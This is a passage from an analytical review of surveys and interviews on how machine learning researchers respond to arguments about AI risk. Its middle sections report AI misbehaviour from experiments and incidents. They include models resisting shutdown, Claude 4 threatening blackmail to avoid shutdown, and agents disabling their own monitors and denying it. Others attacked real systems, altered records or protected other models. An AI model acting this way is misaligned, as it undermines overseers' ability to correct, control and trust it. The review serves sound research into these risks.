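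Researchers who worked on safety, broadly defined, were among the most likely to accept the arguments. For each field with more than ten people, the table gives the share who called each argument valid at some point. Shermohammed took people's fields from their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person could belong to several fields.

| Field | People | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
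|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety and related topics | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Optimization | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 58% | 58% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 42% | 55% |

The numbers of people are for the question about instrumental incentives. In some fields, one more person answered about alignment. "Near-term safety" mostly means subjects such as privacy, fairness, interpretability and security, so most of these people did not work on the core case for AI risk.

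Fields differed more over the alignment problem than over instrumental incentives. On alignment, the figure was 70 percent for reinforcement learning researchers and 42 percent for language researchers, but the two groups were almost the same on instrumental incentives. This may be partly because people who train systems by reward often see a system earn the reward in a way nobody wanted, as the watering agent with the bucket did, whereas few researchers in any field in early 2022 had seen a system try to avoid being switched off.

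These groups are too small to support fine distinctions. The 43 percent for computer vision has a margin of error of about 22 points. The results also depend on how interviewees are classified. When Shermohammed used their own descriptions of their work instead of their online profiles, the share of deep learning researchers who accepted the alignment argument was 45 percent instead of 65. Under both classifications, the share was high for safety and low for vision and language.

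Researchers who called both arguments valid also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics) and to have a higher h-index, a measure based on how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. Shermohammed checked so many pairs of variables that some correlations like these would appear by chance. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the arguments appealed mainly to people on the margins of the field.

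### Expectations about advanced AI

Of the 97 interviewees, 73 said at some point that systems able to do every current job would eventually exist, and 30 said at some point that they would not. Nine people said both. Some of the 73 gave more than one estimate of the date:

- 32 percent mentioned a date within 50 years;
- 40 percent mentioned 50 to 200 years;
- 18 percent mentioned more than 200 years;
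- 28 percent were very uncertain and gave a wide range.

People who expected advanced AI to arrive were more likely to accept the arguments. The correlation was modest, at 0.28 for the alignment problem and 0.27 for instrumental incentives. Nearly everyone who accepted an argument expected advanced AI, but many who expected it rejected the arguments.

The two questions are logically independent. Both arguments concern what highly intelligent systems would do, so a person could accept them and still think that nobody will ever build such a system. Few interviewees took this position, which suggests that they were not judging validity in the philosopher's sense. Many probably thought they were being asked whether the danger was real, and someone who thought advanced AI impossible would say no to that.

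Agreement was less clearly related to how soon people expected advanced AI. Those who expected it within 50 years and those who expected it after more than 200 were both more likely to agree with the argument about the alignment problem than those in between. But the people in between were the most likely to agree with the argument about instrumental incentives. Because these patterns are inconsistent, the interviews aren't good evidence that shorter timelines led people to accept the arguments.

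### Interest in working on alignment

Gates asked interviewees in various ways whether they would work on alignment, and 55 responded. Of these, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on long-term safety. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, find a more specific research question, or have an incentive such as funding. The others mostly felt that the problem was not theirs to solve, wanted to see examples in current systems, or thought they were poorly placed to help.

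Thirteen out of 55 is 24 percent, but that probably overstates interest in the whole group. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask those who thought that advanced AI would never arrive or that the arguments were invalid. If none of the 42 researchers outside the 55 were interested, the share would fall to 13 out of 97, or 13 percent.

People who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on the problem as people who did not. Fifty people gave clear answers to both questions. Of the 37 who had called the argument valid, 12 (32 percent) were interested or already doing such work, and the other 25 were not interested. Of the 13 who had not called it valid, 4 (31 percent) were interested. The second group is small, and Gates's choices about whom to ask may have left out its least interested members.

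The neuroscientist was one of many who put the subject off, calling it "something to get to eventually". The neuroscientist said that their own field was not contributing to the danger, and that to take the subject up sooner they would need to be convinced that AI was heading toward an existential risk within the next few years.

### Other interview studies

Interviewees in an earlier study had given similar answers about who was responsible for dealing with the problem. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists about catastrophic risks and how to govern them. About half worked in AI and half in biotechnology. The journal received the paper in January 2021, a year before Gates began interviewing. Nathan and Hyams found interviewees through contacts and introductions, and more than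 a third were at the top of their field, whereas Gates spoke mainly to people early in their careers.

Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", a strong interest in understanding and building things that leaves little attention for policy questions. One senior AI researcher found such questions "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about them. Another interviewee said computer scientists knew that someone would have to create laws and institutions to control what they were building, but tended to think it was "somebody else's job".

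The same senior AI researcher told Nathan and Hyams that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Gates's results a year or more later seem to contradict this, but both can be true, because a person can call an argument valid in an interview and then give it no further thought. The remark is also one person's impression of other people's opinions, and it may be wrong.

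Nathan and Hyams have evidence of that second possibility. Their interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions who cared about governance in a profession that did not. Nathan and Hyams leave open whether researchers underestimate how much their colleagues care or the study attracted unusually concerned people. Similarly, of the 41 interviewees who told Gates how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. Gates's response rate was below 5 percent, so those interviews cannot show which explanation is right either.

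*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about what their community is trying to achieve. The interviewer deliberately avoided the details of philosophical arguments, and answers from people who already work on safety could not have shown how machine learning researchers in general respond to them.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Field and colleagues, reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviews were about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the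 leading companies. Gates had found almost no difference between academia and industry, but had asked about different arguments and had not focused on the leading companies.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is much higher than any level of agreement in Gates's interviews, but it does not show that acceptance of the core risk case rose between 2022 and 2025. Field and colleagues chose prominent researchers, and a sample of 25 can't represent the profession. Worry about automated research is also different from accepting the core risk case. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems to themselves. Someone could fear the power this would give a few organizations while expecting the systems to follow instructions exactly.

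## The objections researchers raise first, and how they have held up

People who rejected Gates's two arguments tended to give the same few reasons. Some doubted that advanced AI would ever exist. Others expected ordinary engineering, testing or human oversight to deal with the problem, or thought nobody would give a machine such a dangerous objective. Others replied that people have conflicting aims too, that alignment need not be perfect, or that misuse of AI was a bigger worry.

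Several of these objections rested on what AI systems could do in early 2022. Later evidence has weakened the claims that advanced AI is out of reach, that people would have to design dangerous goals into it, and that current systems show no sign of trouble. The evidence on testing and oversight is mixed. The objection about misuse is mostly about priorities, so this kind of evidence can't settle it.

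### How common the objections were in Field's survey

Field used a language model to pick out the main objections in Gates's transcripts and turned them into nine statements, some for an objection and some against one. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows respondents' answers before they read a passage about AI.

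| Statement | Agreed | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
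| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

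Between 35 and 43 percent of respondents supported each of four objections. Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Industry staff were somewhat more inclined to see future AIs as tools and to call the risks overstated, but their averages are consistent with a group of only 14 people, so chance could explain the difference.

Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly with the claims about the off switch and overstated risks. Their averages are consistent with a group of only seven people, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The difference is unsurprising, since most of them came from an AI safety fellowship.

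Some people who called the risks overstated still took them seriously. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements, since 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 5 percent can call the risks overstated because others put it at 50 percent.

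### Advanced AI will not come

The 30 interviewees who told Gates at some point that AI would never do every human job most often gave as their reason that they couldn't see current progress leading there. In a 2022 talk about the interviews, Gates listed other reasons: that human creativity or biology is special, that a machine would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain completely. Gates usually replied that evolution had produced human intelligence and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. That is a reason to think advanced AI is possible, but not a reason to expect it by any particular date.

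The objection based on current progress has held up worst. When Gates described the state of the art to interviewees, the main example was GPT-3, a language model that could write passable text and some simple code. By October 2026, OpenAI was using AI agents for internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent that can do a programmer's work may not be able to do every human job, but a researcher who concluded from GPT-3's abilities that AI never would do so would need a new reason.

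Field's respondents doubted the methods as well as the date. Only 27 percent agreed that existing paradigms could produce AGI, and one wrote that neural techniques, including language models, never could. Systems built with those methods have kept gaining abilities that skeptics could once cite as beyond them. This progress doesn't directly refute the respondents' doubts, because a method can improve for years and then stall.

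A more defensible version of the objection is that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, however good the software becomes. Someone who believes this can accept every recent advance and still expect decades of warning. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between two people who follow AI forecasting, one participant concedes that the claim is too imprecise for a yes-or-no forecast but thinks people could test it by agreeing on a set of indicators and watching which worldview fits them better.

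How far away AGI would have to be to justify waiting depends partly on priorities. Gates had some sympathy with interviewees who wanted to wait, because people who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning and could hardly have made much progress on its risks. Gates thought waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away. The case for waiting is much weaker if AGI could arrive within 20 years.

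### Show me an example in a current system

Some interviewees said they would need to see the problem in current systems before they would work on it. For the alignment problem, Gates gave an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a program to learn to win the race, but they rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in one corner of the course collecting bonuses. For instrumental incentives, Gates acknowledged in the talk, "We don't have these instrumental incentive things arising in current systems."

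Researchers have since produced examples in experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most thorough of these experiments, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

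Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models in the prompt to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 percent when they made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if that interrupted its task. It fell to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

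Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the experiment, it used a single kind of task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Clearer instructions also reduced the resistance. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers studied the same setting and read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they stated explicitly that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

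In another widely discussed experiment, Claude 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. If so, the case would be poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model was copying a familiar character from fiction instead of working out what its goals required. The explanation would be less reassuring about safety, because a threat does the same damage whatever its origin.

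In October 2026, two companies disclosed misbehavior that had occurred during their own work. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI reported that on October 3 an agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, after someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then denied weakening the safeguards.

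OpenAI said it did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too strictly or had some tendency to evade monitoring. The first explanation fits the October 3 case well, because an agent told to send no messages might reasonably count an alert as a message. It fits the denial less well, although an agent can make a false statement by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September, in which models attacked real systems during hacking exercises.

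Contrived test conditions partly explain the earlier incidents. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a model believes its target is imaginary, its behavior is little evidence of how it would treat a real one. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic added that its models stuck to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they did.

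The other common explanation is that the agents were too persistent. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame for their summer incidents on small operational mistakes and on very hard or even impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat.

This explanation is closer to the instrumental argument than it may seem, because persistence also leads the coffee-fetching robot to disable its switch. Such persistence is the narrowest form of the instrumental incentive. It is tied to one task, and a clearer instruction usually fixes it. The core risk case requires a system that protects its goals across many situations, even after people have plainly told it to stop. The 2022 version of the objection, that current systems show nothing of the kind, no longer holds, but a skeptic can still point out that the evidence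 for the broader tendency is thin.

### Nobody would design such an objective

One of the two most common reasons researchers gave for rejecting the argument about instrumental incentives was that an AI chief executive told only to maximize profit is unrealistic, because a sensible developer would build in concern for people from the start. Modern practice gives this objection some support, since companies train their models to follow instructions and decline harmful requests as well as to complete tasks. In a related view, 37 percent of Field's respondents expected future AIs to be tools without goals.

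The usual reply is that nobody designed Gates's boat to go in circles either. More recent results go further, because the unwanted behavior was less closely connected to anything the designers had rewarded. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

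Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to keep other models from being shut down, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. They suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. No developer had set protecting other models as an objective.

The objection is therefore much weaker than it was. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but training can still produce tendencies they did not intend. Some interviewees proposed a simpler precaution, not telling the AI that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to operate in the real world would find this out for itself. The models in the blackmail and shutdown experiments did act on such information when they came across it.

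The remaining hope is that developers will find unwanted tendencies and remove them. Anthropic says that newer models no longer show the behavior it traced to stories about evil AI. The argument is now about what developers can detect rather than what they intend.

### Testing and oversight will catch problems

Many interviewees expected companies to test their AI systems before release and to have people or other AI systems monitor them afterward. They saw the off switch as a last resort. Of Field's respondents, 35 percent agreed that it would always be available.

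The best support for this objection comes from *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of real misbehavior that is still being updated. It includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the catalog had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

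Companies have also added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of a properly built sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had exploited faults in how staff set up some sandboxes.

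"If someone had applied it" is an important condition. OpenAI's two agents weakened the monitoring that should have caught them, and the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Anthropic found its summer incidents by going back through 481 million transcripts, but nobody had stopped the models at the time.

Monitoring may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI introduced its Astra model, the company's own evaluations showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehavior. Google DeepMind's researchers had relied on this kind of reasoning to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown.

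Using AI systems to monitor one another is less useful if they tend to protect each other, because people need the monitors' reports to be accurate. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

Gates replied in 2022 that a future system that reasons as well as a person could foresee that someone might try to stop it, and could copy itself elsewhere or deceive the person checking its decisions. Incidents involving today's agents cannot show whether oversight would work against such a system. They do support a limited version of the objection, that people can detect and stop most current misbehavior when they look for it, but this falls far short of the "always" in Field's statement.

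### Normal development will solve alignment

Interviewees meant several things by this objection, but the basic idea is that a model that ignores its users is a bad product, so companies will fix alignment for the same reason they fix crashes.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more developed version. Models already learn the concept of following instructions from their initial training text, so developers need little further data to make them do it. AI systems about as capable as people might therefore remain obedient even with much wider powers than they had in training. Developers could then direct them to solve the harder problem of aligning systems more capable than humans. In the essay's example, 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, could do more research in months than the field has done so far.

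The plan depends on those first systems being trustworthy and on people being able to tell that they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing systems less capable than humans should not be very hard, and that the real difficulty begins when they become smarter than their overseers. On that view, we should expect success with today's models whether or not the hard part has a solution. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, adequate understanding is unlikely to arrive before it is needed, and it is "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded."

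*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects two optimistic claims, that safety will be solved on its own and that an "AI scientist" will solve it. Thorstad is skeptical of the danger itself, but he gives another reason to doubt this optimism. He argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the agents perform worse. If so, a company competing on performance has a reason to leave these methods out. Gates made a similar point about economic incentives in 2022.

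The evidence since then is mixed. Developers have removed some faults, such as the blackmail, through routine product improvements, but they have also released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice, and they would notice little wrong with a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. The objection is a reasonable forecast about ordinary faults, but it is still a guess about systems that people cannot easily check.

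### Perfect alignment is not needed, and humans are misaligned too

Researchers who raise either of these objections accept that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals but deny that the result must be disastrous. They raise the first in response to the word "exactly" in Gates's alignment argument, since people get by with imperfect software, employees and governments. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes the aim of alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" instead of love for humanity, and says humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence.

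Thorstad's point that agents can have several goals is a more precise reason to think partial success might be enough. If respect for human wishes is one of those goals, it may outweigh the agent's reasons to resist shutdown. It is even harder to infer that an agent would resist if its actions would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the things it might value. The alarming conclusion requires assuming either that the agent gives no weight to human welfare or that its other goals can outweigh the disaster.

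An advocate of the core risk case can accept this logic and reply that developers do not yet know how to reliably give an agent the right goals with enough weight. The two sides then disagree about how large an error people could tolerate. Gates answered that a system able to prevent its own shutdown might give people only one attempt, so any mistake would be permanent. Imperfections are ordinary engineering problems as long as people can correct the system, which they have been able to do so far. Experience with those systems does not show how much imperfection would be safe in one that nobody could correct.

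A similar objection compares AI with humans. Ambitious and selfish people are common, and societies have survived them through laws, rivals and shared interests. Gates saw three differences. Most people have far less power than a very advanced AI might have. People's values also differ less from each other's than an AI's might, because people share a biology and much of their culture. And people design AI systems, so they have a chance to get an AI's values right, which they don't have with each other.

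*AI Survival Stories*, in a reply to critics, notes that states avoid war partly because they fear the damage their rivals could do, and that such deterrence works only between parties of roughly comparable power. Humanity might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. The reply also concedes that, over thousands of years, states run a serious risk of causing extinction-level disasters, so the human record is less comforting than the objection suggests.

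Both objections still stand, because they depend on how much more powerful AI systems will be than the people and institutions around them. They are persuasive if AI remains one powerful actor among many, but much less reassuring if one system, or a group of cooperating systems, could overpower the rest.

### Misuse matters more

Twenty-nine interviewees discussed the two arguments further, and 17 of them said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment. Eleven said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thought the war had influenced some of these answers.

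Field's respondents expressed similar views. One said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. Another objected to the focus on rogue AI and pointed to harms that build up slowly across society, such as fake news, rising inequality and autonomous weapons that make military conflict more likely.

None of this contradicts the core case for AI risk. A person can think that an AI system might one day resist its makers and still choose to work on the harms of surveillance, because they are affecting people now. Evidence about how likely each danger is could inform that choice, but it could not establish how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a smaller but certain harm, or how much weight future generations deserve.

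The two dangers are also harder to separate than the objection implies. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, testers told the models to attack simulated targets, and the models attacked real ones. The company considered similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. But a criminal who did ask for one might have no more control over the target than the testers had.

Field's data suggest that priorities and factual beliefs are hard to separate too. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave 1.8. Whether an off switch will work is a factual question, and the answer should not depend on how much someone wants the technology. Trusting the switch may make people want AGI sooner, or the influence may run the other way, and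 the direction can't be determined from a survey that measured both views only once.

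## Tests of whether exposure changes minds

A study of whether an argument changes people's views needs to ask them the same questions before and after they meet it. The test is better if it also compares their answers with those of similar people who met a different argument or none. Among studies of machine learning researchers, only Field's appears to have done both, and it found shifts toward concern that were too small to distinguish from chance. Studies with weaker designs had more striking results. Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and an audience at Harvard raised its estimates of the risk after a talk. Forecasters who argued with each other for four months in 2022 hardly changed their views.

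### Field's reading experiment

Partway through Field's survey, the software gave each respondent one of four passages at random. Reading it took less than five minutes. The passages came from:

- "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell summarizes the worries about alignment;
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's well-known warning about technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI;
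- "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a vivid account of what AI may do in the near future;
- a WIRED news article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk.

Respondents rated Field's nine statements about AI before and after reading. The news article served as the control. People may change their answers just because they have spent ten minutes thinking about AI, so a shift among the other readers would be evidence that the arguments had an effect only if it was larger than the shift in the control group.

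After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field concluded that the data were too weak to show an effect, and the four texts produced similar responses. Russell's passage got the highest ratings for being "plausible and convincing", but readers who already agree with a text can find it convincing without changing their minds.

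Field takes the small shifts as a sign that researchers hold settled worldviews that resist new arguments. The experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Before the reading, answers to the statement that the risks are overstated had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of 22, using the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, Field would have needed a true difference of about

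2.8 × 1.19 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 1.0 point.

A difference that large would arise if every reader of Russell moved a full step, for example from "agree" to "neutral", while readers of the news article did not move. Five-minute texts on any subject rarely have an effect that large.

Field could detect smaller differences by comparing how much each person changed instead of comparing final answers. How much smaller depends on the correlation between people's first and second answers, which Field does not report. If it were 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable difference would fall to about 0.6 points, still more than a third of the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers on the same statement. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point would take about 140 readers per text, more than Field had in total. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but Field would probably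 have missed a modest one.

Other features of the experiment could have hidden or created an effect. The control article was about malicious use of AI, so it may also have changed how worried its readers were. Respondents gave their second set of answers minutes after the first, and some may have repeated themselves to be consistent. If some of the 24 people who dropped out left because the passage annoyed them, those who stayed would look more receptive than the full group. Field also did not check whether the small shifts lasted.

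Some readers explained why they were unmoved. Several objected to extending past trends into the future, which suggests that they had read Aschenbrenner. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." These readers rejected a forecast of fast progress, which is different from rejecting the core case for AI risk.

### Which texts researchers like

Gates and Collin Burns had already run a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), in which about 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences went through eight introductory essays and recorded talks, about three and a half hours of material. They rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, all on seven-point scales. The table gives the overall ranking and the order in which the raters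 received the material.

| Overall rank | Author | Title | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More Is Different for AI" | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1st (with Russell) |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7th |
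| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st (with Bowman) |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 3rd |

Gates and Burns concluded that the raters preferred technical material written by machine learning researchers for others in the field, and liked philosophical material less. In their comments, the raters often asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and complained of speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates's talk is a partial exception to the preference for material by machine learning researchers, because Gates was not an AI researcher, but it reported what about 100 of the raters' peers had said in the interviews.

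With so few raters, chance could easily produce some of the differences, such as the gap in average liking between Steinhardt's posts (5.7) and Gates's talk (5.4). The top and bottom of the ranking are more consistent, with Steinhardt first on all three scales and Carlsmith last or tied for last on each.

The reason is less clear. The raters could see who had written each piece, so they may have been responding to reputation as well as style. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post suggested swapping the authors' names to test this. Others pointed out that the texts also make different claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly that the danger is real, so the raters may have disliked their conclusion more than their presentation. The raters also saw the pieces in a fixed order,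 and someone who has just watched Carlsmith's talk may judge Cotra's essay differently from someone who starts with it.

Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the material had changed the raters' views, so the ratings measure only how much it appealed to them. A researcher could enjoy Steinhardt's posts without changing their views, and one who disliked Carlsmith's talk might keep thinking about it. The material also dates from 2022 or earlier. A text written today could cite the shutdown experiments and the incidents of 2026 to meet the demand for evidence, but neither Field nor Gates and Burns tested such a text.

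### An evening talk at Harvard

The clearest rise in concern was in an audience whose members were mostly not machine learning researchers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes discussing the subject with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares reported a survey of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was helping to measure his own effect on the audience.

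People answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but it could only move in steps from one range to the next. Most people (61 percent) stayed in the same range.

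| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person with no earlier exposure | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

An argument should move people most when they first hear it, and the table fits that. All the groups had given similar estimates beforehand, but afterward people with less exposure tended to give higher estimates than people with more, so the newcomers were not catching up with better-informed people. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts could make better use of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing. However, only two of the ten experts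 changed their answers, which is too few to show a trend.

People rated their earlier exposure only after the event, so the talk may have produced part of this pattern. Someone impressed by the talk might decide they had known little before, which would link low exposure to large shifts even if prior knowledge made no difference.

This was also a self-selected general audience with no control group, and its starting estimates were far above those in surveys of AI researchers. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number just after listening to Soares, although they answered anonymously. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present are in the matched group. Another 40 answered beforehand but not afterward, and if the talk did not change their estimates, the average rise is too high.

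### What Gates's interviewees reported later

In late July 2022, five to six months after 97 machine learning researchers were interviewed, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. According to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 42 of those who replied (51 percent) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said that it had led them to take new action at work.

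Gates had also asked some interviewees during the interviews whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 (41 percent) said yes. Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, and asked it mainly in later interviews. If none of the other interviewees changed their minds, the share of all 97 would be 25 percent.

People who reported a change of mind on the day of the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). This suggests that the later answers were not random, but some people may simply be inclined to answer yes both times. Of the 19 people who had said their minds were not changed, seven still reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have meant that the interview gave them something to think about.

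People could report an effect without having been persuaded, because Gates asked about a "lasting effect" without asking which belief had changed or in which direction. About 60 percent of the people who had never called the alignment argument valid reported an effect, compared with 45 percent of those who had. Some of the first group may have accepted the argument later. Others may have found it interesting but wrong, or become surer of their objections. It would therefore be a mistake to say the interviews persuaded half of the researchers.

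The answers about new action are closer to evidence of a practical effect, though Gates did not ask what the action was. None of the 12 people who reported new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and all 11 said they had done nothing new. With so few people this could be chance, but it is a reason not to predict what people will do from the interest they express in a conversation.

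The study had no control group, so we can't know how many researchers would have changed their beliefs without being interviewed. AI was in the news throughout those months, and the interviewees worked in the field. Gates could have invited twice as many people, interviewed a random half, and asked everyone in July what they thought of the two arguments.

The interviewees were also replying to Gates personally, and may have found it awkward to say that the interview had made no difference. Politeness can't explain every answer, since 40 people said their beliefs had not changed and 70 reported no new action.

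### Four months of argument

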